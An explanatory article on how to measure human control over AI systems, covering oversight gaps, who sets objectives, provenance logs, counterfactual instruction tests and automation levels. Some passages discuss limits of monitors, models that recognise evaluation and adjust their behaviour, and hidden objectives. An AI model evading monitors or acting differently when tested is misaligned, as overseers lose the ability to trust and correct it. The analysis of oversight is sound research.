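# Indicators of Human Control over Powerful AI Systems

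## What control means and what capability scores leave out

Human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability of identifiable people to set the system's purpose, limit what it does, and correct or stop it in time. Engineers and psychologists have studied human control of other automatic machinery for decades, in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. Much of the current interest comes from AI agents, systems that take many steps and use tools with little or no human input between steps. An agent with a programming task can write the code, run it, read the error messages and try again before anyone has looked at the first attempt.

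Most published measurements of AI systems come from capability benchmarks, which are sets of tasks on which researchers score a system's performance. A high score shows that the system can do the tasks, but not who chose its work, which files and accounts it may access, or whether anybody could halt it partway through. Those are facts about the people and the organisation around the system, and they need separate indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. For instance, the share of an agent's actions that a person approves beforehand is a rough indicator of control, though it is easy to inflate.

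### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by timing and level, though writers on AI policy often use the terms interchangeably. In this account, control acts before or during a system's operation and belongs to the people who build and run it. Examples include a hard-coded limit and an engineer's power to shut the system down. Oversight happens either after the fact or at a higher level, with managers, boards and regulators, and includes audits, accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight more often finds them, repairs the damage, or gives a firm a reason to avoid the next one.

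Oversight and control depend on each other. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release, counts as oversight in this scheme, but it prevents harm only if somebody then changes the system, and that change is a control. Whether something counts as oversight or control also depends on how the system is defined. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad parts. The inspector oversees the system if it is defined as the machinery alone, but is part of the control if the definition includes both machinery and inspector. Management decides which definition to use, and Manheim and Homewood argue that the choice affects how a firm then runs the line.

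Other papers draw the line between control and oversight differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says an actor has oversight of the use of AI to do AI research and development to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, which makes control a part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and judges it effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe.

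The disagreement over "oversight" and "control" is mostly about labels, and it does little harm as long as whoever publishes a measurement states what they counted. For measurement, oversight can be defined as understanding what a system does and using that understanding to check and correct it, while control also includes the power to set the system's purpose. For example, a team could review every line of code an agent writes but have no say in what the agent builds.

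All of these definitions include understanding. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures the one thing every form of oversight needs, so they put little weight on the claim that a system has a "human in the loop". In some automated processes, a person's whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, and the design leaves no room for their judgment. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

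Speed can also prevent a willing and competent supervisor from overseeing a system. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers fix its limits in advance, which they can do because they know the system thoroughly. AI-written changes to a large program are a harder case. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of such changes is not meaningful, because even the program's developers very often do not understand what a change will do. That is a strong claim, since tests can catch some of what a reader misses, and researchers can measure how much reviewers catch.

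### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers came to the subject by asking when a person is answerable for harm done by a machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) restates for engineers.

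The first condition, tracking, requires a system made up of people and AI to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury column moves when the room's temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, a system under meaningful control should change its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change.

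The second condition, tracing, requires the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects to be traceable to at least one person who designs or works with the system and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. The supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules lacks that understanding, however attentively he watches the road.

A hiring tool that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use as a test case shows how a system can fail both conditions while a person appears to be in charge. The tool scores the facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice in candidates' recorded video answers, after training on interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets the pass mark and hopes, among other things, for a more diverse workforce. But the score rises with a candidate's resemblance to well-rated current employees, which may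 have no connection to diversity, so tracking is doubtful. Tracing fails on the employer's side because nobody there receives an explanation of how the tool arrives at a score. The employer would still do well on a checklist because a human sets the pass mark.

The word "relevant" is a weak point in these conditions because it leaves open whether the reasons that count are the user's, the operator's or those of the person affected. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and they report that critics find the whole concept ill-defined, but it does suggest tests. To test tracking, one can change the reasons (withdraw a permission, announce a new priority) and see whether the system's behaviour changes with them. To test tracing, one can pick something the system did and look for a person who can explain it.

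The same paper adds that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Its other test case, an automated car, breaks this rule. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, yet expects the driver to stay alert and take over on request. The car also cannot check whether the driver is awake.

### Capability, output, speed and scale

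Four kinds of numbers now dominate discussion of AI progress, and none of them was designed to measure control.

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remained unclear. METR, an independent evaluation group, posts new values on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success, p(t), on a task that takes a human expert time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5.

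A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, a misreading METR corrects in its FAQ. The operator decides how long an agent runs unsupervised. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists the best current model at 174.

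*Output.* StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI writes more than 90% of the code the company needs, under its engineers' supervision. The percentage would be the same if the engineers read every line or none. The supervision is what bears on control, and the statement includes no figure for it. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates how far AI leads a piece of work, is more relevant to control than the share of code AI writes.

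Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. The speed of progress inside a single company is harder to establish. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's pace, though with many uncertainties.

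Analysts measure scale by counting computing power or agents. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* reports that in one of Anthropic's demonstrations, more than a thousand agents spent eight days building a computer operating system. One person working eight hours a day would have had less than four minutes for each agent's entire contribution, so they could not have read all the work as it was produced. The project may still have been supervised, since people can also use sampling, automated tests or other agents.

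| Family | A current figure | Control question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 174 on the Epoch index (Globaia) | Who may put the ability to use, and for what? |
| Output | Over 90% of Anthropic's code (StartupCafe) | Who decided what to build, and who understood the code before it ran? |
| Speed | 14 index points a year (Epoch AI) | Can reviewers and rules change as fast as the systems do? |
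| Scale | Over 1,000 agents on one project (Astera) | How many agents can one person follow, and who can halt them all? |

### One model, two organisations

Suppose two online shops use the same version of the same model to handle customer refunds. The model has the same time horizon and Epoch index score in both, and the shops run the same number of agents doing the same amount of work. The first shop requires a named employee to approve any refund above a set sum and any change to customer records, and its security team can revoke the agents' access to the payment system. The second shop has given its agents permanent access, requires no approvals, and has never decided who could revoke the access or how.

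One Friday evening the agents in both shops misread a new returns policy and start paying refunds that customers aren't owed, at a rate of sixty an hour. In the first shop, larger refunds wait for approval. An employee notices an unusual number of requests, and the security team revokes the agent's access after half an hour, when at most about thirty wrong payments have gone out. In the second shop, the payments continue until someone opens the accounts on Monday morning, sixty hours and 3,600 wrong payments later. The model made the same mistake in both shops, and its scores would not have helped a bank or an insurer tell them apart.

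The first shop's losses also depend on speed. If the agents worked twice as fast and the security team did not, those losses would double even if the shop's rules stayed the same.

Still, the first shop should not get full marks for its rules alone. An approval rule and a power to revoke make control possible, but showing that people exercise it takes separate evidence. If the shop's employee faces four hundred requests a day and approves them all, the shop has the tick-box arrangement that Manheim and Homewood warn about. If nobody has ever tried the revocation procedure, it may not work when it is needed.

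A real product comes close to the first half of the example. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). The releases provide little information about approvals or revocation inside the organisations that use either version, but they show that a developer can vary who may do what with a model while the model itself stays fixed.

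### What capability scores do establish

Control is always against some particular harm, and capability measurements help show which harms a model could cause. A model that cannot find weaknesses in software needs no special safeguards against doing so. Anthropic would have little reason to restrict access to Mythos if the model were useless for cyberattacks and dangerous biology. As an example of a harmless application, Manheim and Homewood mention a text adventure game that runs on language models, where oversight is arguably unnecessary because the game adds little risk of its own. They add that developers find it easy to call an application harmless without thinking about it.

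Rising capability scores are also a reason to expect that an organisation will need more oversight than it did last year. As systems get better at tasks, people hand over more of them, including more important ones, and a wrong decision by a system that runs a whole research programme does more damage than a wrong line of code. Chan and colleagues include benchmark results among the measures they recommend, as a leading indicator of whether AI could take over research work.

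A low score is limited evidence that a system is safe, for two reasons. First, although passing a test proves an ability, a system may fail only because the testers set it up badly. Chan and colleagues list sensitivity to the test set-up among the known faults of these evaluations. Second, the result applies only to the model tested, and with the index rising by 14 points a year, a more capable successor may be months away.

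Greater capability does not necessarily increase the need for oversight, because better systems may make fewer mistakes. The need depends roughly on the number of errors multiplied by the damage each one does. If a new model makes half as many errors but its users trust it with work in which each error does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half. If they keep it on the old work, the expected damage falls by half. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases, and only the users' decision about what to delegate differs.

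### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues offer a way to put the two sides together. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight achieved is how much it gets. The oversight gap is the difference:

gap = demand − achieved

A third quantity, oversight capacity, is the ability to provide oversight, which depends on people with enough expertise, their working hours and monitoring tools. Capacity does not guarantee that oversight is achieved, because an organisation may leave its people and tools unused to save money or through negligence.

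A hypothetical software team shows why it is useful to distinguish how much review is needed, how much is possible and how much is done. Each week the team produces 100 changes that need careful review. It could review 80 but reviews only 50, which leaves a gap of 50 changes, 30 of which it could close without hiring anyone. Coding agents then double the output to 200 changes. They also free the engineers from routine work and come with review tools, so the team could now review 220. With the same technology and capacity, the gap disappears if the team reviews all 200 changes, but triples to 150 if the engineers spend the freed time on new features and still review only 50.

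Counting reviewed changes can make a team's oversight look better than it is, because reviewers can miss faults in the changes they look at. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a first measure. If reviewers look at 90% of the outputs, spot half of the failures in them and repair 80% of those they spot, they have dealt with 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of all failures, much less than the 90% coverage figure alone would suggest.

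Automation could narrow the gap in several ways. It frees researchers' time for checking. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that human colleagues do not. They can also be monitored continuously, whereas people would rightly resent such monitoring. AI tools may become better than people at finding faults, or at least cheaper. Chan and colleagues compare the situation with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine code and still have it behave roughly as they intend. But programmers can rely on the translation step because errors in it are rare, and it is disputed whether agents will carry out instructions as dependably.

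The reasons to expect a wider gap are at least as concrete. Automated researchers produce more experiments and more code per week than people can read. Their results may be harder to follow, for example if they rest on unfamiliar mathematics. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to notice problems. Faster progress would leave less time for each decision while making each decision more important.

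Demand for oversight depends heavily on what organisations do with the time they save, as in the software team's case. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend it making systems more capable, which would raise demand again. They do not claim to know whether demand would rise or fall overall, and they point out that there is little data even on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. The paper covers only what raises or lowers demand, not its absolute level, because oversight costs money and slows research, and people differ on how much money and speed they would give up for safety.

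The answer also depends on whose oversight is meant. If automation leaves a company with a handful of researchers, each directing many closely monitored agents, the company may have closed its own oversight gap. Oversight by the outside world would still be weaker, because fewer people would take part in decisions about which dangerous capabilities to develop and release, and fewer colleagues could object.

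## Who sets the objectives

An objective is what an AI system is supposed to bring about. Objectives exist at several levels, from an organisation's priorities down to a single task, and a person may set the objectives at one level while an AI system sets them at the next. Anyone measuring who sets the objectives therefore has to state which level they are measuring.

### Five levels

Suppose the managers of an AI company decide that its priority is making its models cheaper to run. A research group turns this priority into an agenda, a list of compression methods to try this year. An engineer picks one method and gives an agent the task of shrinking a model to half its size without losing accuracy. The agent breaks the task into subgoals, such as removing the parts of the model that contribute least and retraining the rest. Finally, somebody has to write the test of success, perhaps a set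 of questions that the smaller model must still answer correctly.

The agent works towards whatever the test of success rewards, so even seemingly technical choices about the test can change the objective. For example, if all the questions are in English, the agent can pass while ruining the model's ability to use Spanish. It would then be pursuing an objective that nobody at the company chose.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and AI agents designed every experiment. The problem was an open one in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly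 a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so even a rubric written by people captured only part of what the company would want from such a method.

People can also control the details of an AI system's work without controlling its direction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction between proximal reasons, which concern a single action, and distal reasons, which are the plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or give way but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a manager who approves each of an agent's experiments has little control over the research programme if she never questioned the AI-written plan that set its direction.

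### A survey of high-stakes decisions

The seventh of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is a survey about AI's part in an AI company's most important decisions. Examples are launching a large training run, dividing computing power between teams and deploying a model. Most of these belong to the upper two levels, priorities and agendas. For each decision, researchers would tick everything that applies:

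- AI generated the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- People adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes.
- AI flagged a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe what oversight they exercised over it.

To collect the data, a company first has to list the decisions that count. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run, so that people also don't have to reconstruct events months later. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive because the answers could expose a company's strategy. They recommend reporting it confidentially to governments and possibly publishing only an industry-wide total.

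The five boxes have very different implications for human control. An AI system that flags a risk leaves the decision with people and may well improve it. A system that wrote the list of options may have largely settled the decision before people considered it, which is called agenda control. Adding the ticks into one score would hide this difference, so a company should publish the share of decisions for each box separately. If AI drafted the memo for 70% of decisions and people adopted its recommendation unchanged in 20%, the 20% is more important for judging human control.

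Respondents may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, as Chan and colleagues warn. They may also be honestly mistaken, for instance if they think an idea was their own when it came from an AI summary they read days earlier. The survey also misses choices that nobody treats as decisions, such as continuing a project each year because no one proposes stopping it. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues still listed choosing the decisions and designing the survey as future work, so the metric was a proposal without results.

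### A log of where objectives come from

A provenance log would rely less on memory. It would record the original wording of every objective an organisation adopts, who or what proposed it, each later change and its author, the rejected alternatives, and the name of the person who approved it. Parts of this already exist for code. Chan and colleagues mention a standard that Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, proposed for labelling AI-generated code.

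Suppose a research department adopts 40 objectives in a quarter and a manager signs every one. The department can truthfully report 100% human approval. But according to its log, AI proposed 30 of the objectives and managers approved 27 of those without edits, so about two-thirds of the department's objectives are exactly as AI wrote them. The managers may have found the drafts excellent, or they may have stopped reading them. The number of rejections helps distinguish these cases, because managers who also turned down 60 AI proposals that quarter are more likely to have read the drafts than managers who turned down none.

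A signature is also weak evidence of human control if the signer could not have refused. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that people who sign off need adequate evidence, time and powers to act. The log should therefore include what the signer had read and how long the decision took.

Even a complete log is easy to defeat, by accident or on purpose. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot for ideas and enter one under her own name. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. Their example is a bibliography, in which an invented reference can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches the literature. Similarly, the manager's entry looks the same whether the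 idea was hers or the chatbot's, and an auditor would need her chat history or an interview to tell which.

The opposite error occurs when a person works out an objective in detail and asks an AI only to write it up, because a crude log would list the AI as the source. Agents can also produce thousands of subgoals a day, far too many for anyone to sign, so a log can support only spot checks below the task level.

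### Changing the instruction

Knowing who wrote an objective is of little use if the system ignores it. Evaluators can check for this by changing the human instruction and recording whether the result changes. This counterfactual test turns the tracking condition of meaningful human control into an experiment.

The tester needs three versions of an instruction: the original, one with a single meaningful change, and one that says the same as the original in other words. Before running anything, the tester writes down what result the meaningful change should produce. The agent then works through each version several times, and the tester calculates

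effect = share of predicted results after the real change − share of the same results after the rewording

For example, an agent is told to recommend the cheapest of several suppliers. The changed instruction asks for the fastest one, which the tester knows is supplier B. The agent picks B in 17 of 20 runs with the changed instruction and in 4 of 20 with the reworded one, so the effect is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. An effect near zero would mean the person's instruction made no difference to the choice.

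Rerunning an agent's task under a different instruction requires a saved copy of the original instruction, the files and tools the agent had, and enough money to repeat the work. These are easy to get for a short task. But a company can't rerun its year under a different strategy, so analysts studying higher-level objectives have to look for occasions when the priorities actually changed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one such change of priority. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI examined fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use changed little because researchers used the machines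 for other work. The restriction seems to have worked if the objective was to secure one model, but not if it was to slow research overall. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so other causes are possible.

An agent can pass the test and still be untrustworthy. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and a hidden objective might affect behaviour only in situations the tester never tried. The test also doesn't show who wrote the instruction. The agent will respond to a change in wording just as reliably whether a manager wrote the instruction or only signed an AI's draft, so evaluators also need a log of who drafted it.

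### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For its main evidence, it sorted the output of its coding agents into six phases of AI research, the first of which is deciding what to work on. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write).

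The share of tokens spent on planning is poor evidence of how much agents influence researchers' decisions, because a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. Planning would be a tiny share of the output even if every researcher asked an agent each morning what to do and then did it. A count of coding-agent output also leaves out advice from ordinary chatbots. OpenAI itself reports that researchers are delegating higher-level tasks more often than before.

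A second figure is more informative, though it concerns direction given during a task. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People evidently still steer agents during long tasks. But OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that changed the agent's goal from those that fixed a technical problem, and neither kind is evidence of who chose the task.

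Anthropic says that people supply the goal in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. It says people are better, for now, at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. It uses an employee's career as an illustration: a newcomer repairs a broken export button, a more experienced employee finds out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, its Claude models are still far behind people at choosing goals.

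Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had made the better suggestion. The judge preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%.

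The 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the human choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The next step in an investigation is also only a subgoal, much narrower than a research agenda. Most importantly, the test measures a capability, not how often researchers let a model choose.

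The companies' statements may well be true, but neither post gives the number of important decisions or the share that began as AI proposals. Metric 7 or a provenance log would supply those figures. Anthropic adds that its employees, working with highly capable models, now have far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue. Setting priorities there must partly mean choosing among them, and it would help to know how many the models suggested.

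### Individual users

Outside companies, people use AI assistants to decide whether to take a job or leave a partner. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test whether assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. The benchmark covers six behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Mean score of 25 models |
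|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value (a love of palindromes, say) that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
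| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate queries. Automatic quality checks and a search for variety then cut these to 500. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies by deducting points from ten. In the learning tests, for instance, a reply that gives away the answer loses seven points.

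Of the benchmark's six behaviours, "defer important decisions" is the closest to the question of who sets a person's objectives. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%, while two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored 48.8% and 3.5%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, because they tended to steer users away from their unusual values. An assistant that always obeys will do well on avoiding value manipulation and badly on deferring decisions, so an average over all six behaviours means little, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard.

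The scores also do not reliably rise with capability. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12% and 24%. One Claude 3.5 model was good at asking clarifying questions until the testers added almost anything to the query, even a word limit. Because models can be this sensitive to changes in a query, a counterfactual test needs a reworded version for comparison.

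People disagree about what supporting agency means. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The grading model's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58. The tests use only single messages in English, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. Because the users are simulated, the scores measure how assistants respond when someone tries to hand over a decision, but not how often people do this.

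In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI classifiers rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand value judgements to the AI, or hand it actions that depend on their values. Regularly asking the AI whether one is a good person counts as a moderate handover of value judgement, and saying that one trusts only the AI's ethical guidance counts as a severe one.

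Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development. Users who handed value judgements over to the AI nearly always asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and seldom objected to it. Some sent messages that the AI had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

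Sharma and colleagues say that a person can defer to an AI without losing control. They focus on whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time has an AI write a public comment on a plan to clear it. That person hasn't lost control if the comment expresses their position. A single transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for harm.

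The study found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. Both results are probably too low, because the method detects regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. Over 95% of the classifiers' ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a severe case rated as moderate would still count as within one level.

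User satisfaction would be a misleading substitute for these measurements. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received higher approval ratings than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

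### Does goal-setting have to stay human?

Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goals of AI systems that serve human purposes. They reason that judging whether a system is still pursuing its goal requires comparing its behaviour with a standard, and that the system's own record is sometimes not enough to settle the comparison. Checking in advance is not enough either, because no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep a given goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which Alan Turing proved impossible. They conclude that checks must continue while the system runs, and that somebody must have the authority to set and change the standard.

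In their view, that authority is a status that institutions grant, separate from the functions a machine can take over. They think AI should analyse and advise on research agendas, product definitions and policy goals, while the person or institution in charge decides. They cite a Canadian tribunal case about an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

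This conclusion goes further than the mathematics, which shows only that some judgements need information from outside the system's record. Li and colleagues accept that a sensor or a database can supply such information. The requirement for a human rests on the premise that the system serves human purposes and on a view about who can hold authority. The proofs will not persuade anyone who thinks an AI could legitimately hold that authority. The requirement is also easy to meet on paper, because company officers who sign whatever an AI drafts still hold formal authority.

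One reply is that people often delegate goals and revise them later. A board lets a chief executive choose the strategy and replaces her if it goes badly. On this view, a research group could likewise let an AI choose the group's agenda for three months and then correct it.

Much of this reply is compatible with the argument, because Li and colleagues allow people to delegate the application of a standard as long as the authority behind it remains traceable. Baum and colleagues recommend something similar for an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, so she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which it must consult her, then inspects what it did and improves the instructions for the next round.

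Revising an AI's goals later keeps people in control only if the revision works, and that is harder with an AI than with a chief executive. Employees pick up the reasons behind their instructions from training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to do the same, so people have to write those reasons down, and they will forget some. People also have to notice that a goal has gone wrong, by a standard that the AI has not shaped. But in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI endorsed went on believing them. The new goal also has to take effect in a system that is already running. Li and colleagues list this as an open question, and a tester could examine it by changing an agent's instruction halfway through a task.

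How long people can wait before they check depends partly on reliability. Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into units and assume that each is correct with a probability of at least p, provided all the earlier ones were. Then L units in a row are all correct with a probability of at least p^L. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

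where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 13 units. With p = 0.99 it rises to 68, so more reliable agents can work for longer between checks.

The formula assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as correct. When an AI chooses the agenda, that is still in question, so an excellent record on assigned tasks doesn't provide a value of p for choosing which tasks are worth doing. A research group that reviews an AI-chosen agenda every three months therefore needs another reason to think that is soon enough, such as a rule that, before the review, the agents may not make commitments people could not undo.

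## How much of the work is handed to AI

Once somebody has set an objective, people must decide how much of the work to do themselves. Delegation means handing a task or a decision to an AI system, with or without review. Researchers usually measure it with automation levels, which rate how people and machines split a task. In September 2026 Anthropic published such ratings for its own research and development (R&D).

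### Automation levels

Automation levels come from engineering psychology. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-step scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it suggests actions, narrowing from a full list to a single action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

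The step from level 5 to level 6 matters for control, although the computer does the same amount of work at both. If the supervisor falls asleep, a level 5 system waits, but a level 6 system acts anyway.

The 2000 paper also separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One machine can be automated to a different level for each function. For example, a hospital scanner might analyse an image entirely by itself but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

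Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a shorter scale, from 0 to 5, for rating how far AI automates each task in AI research. Anthropic writes these ratings as AL0 to AL5. The paper takes its name from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to estimate which jobs AI will affect. The tasks in O\*NET are too broad for tracking AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble, and rated how far current AI automates each one.

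| Level | How Epoch AI divides the work | Example: a training run crashes |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI contributes nothing. | An engineer finds the fault alone. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text. Who does the work, and how, stays the same. | She asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person mostly drives and reviews everything. | AI summarises the logs, and she investigates. |
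| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction. A person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. | She picks the likely causes, and AI writes and runs a test for each. |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. | She tells an agent to find and fix the fault, then approves the repair. |
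| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. | An agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run. |

The person connects the pieces of the work at AL3, and the AI takes this over at AL4. She may still catch a bad repair, but she will know less about the causes the AI considered and dismissed.

The difference between AL4 and AL5 is harder to observe. If the engineer approves every repair within two seconds, she formally supervises the agent, which fits AL4, but she has little involvement in practice, which fits AL5. The scale also lacks the old distinction between asking for permission and allowing time for an objection, since a person could be said to supervise in both cases.

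Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects the task list to change. For instance, human researchers write memos for their colleagues, but AI systems might share results in another way and never need to automate memo-writing. A future AI could also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss most of the work.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

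Anthropic applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. The R&D Automation Index is a prototype measure of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs.

Anthropic began with a sample of its internal records from July 2026, including documents and Slack messages. It extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks and grouped them into 542 broad and narrow categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. The 378 narrowest categories average roughly 40 sampled tasks each. Claude then investigated how people at Anthropic do these tasks and what part AI plays, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

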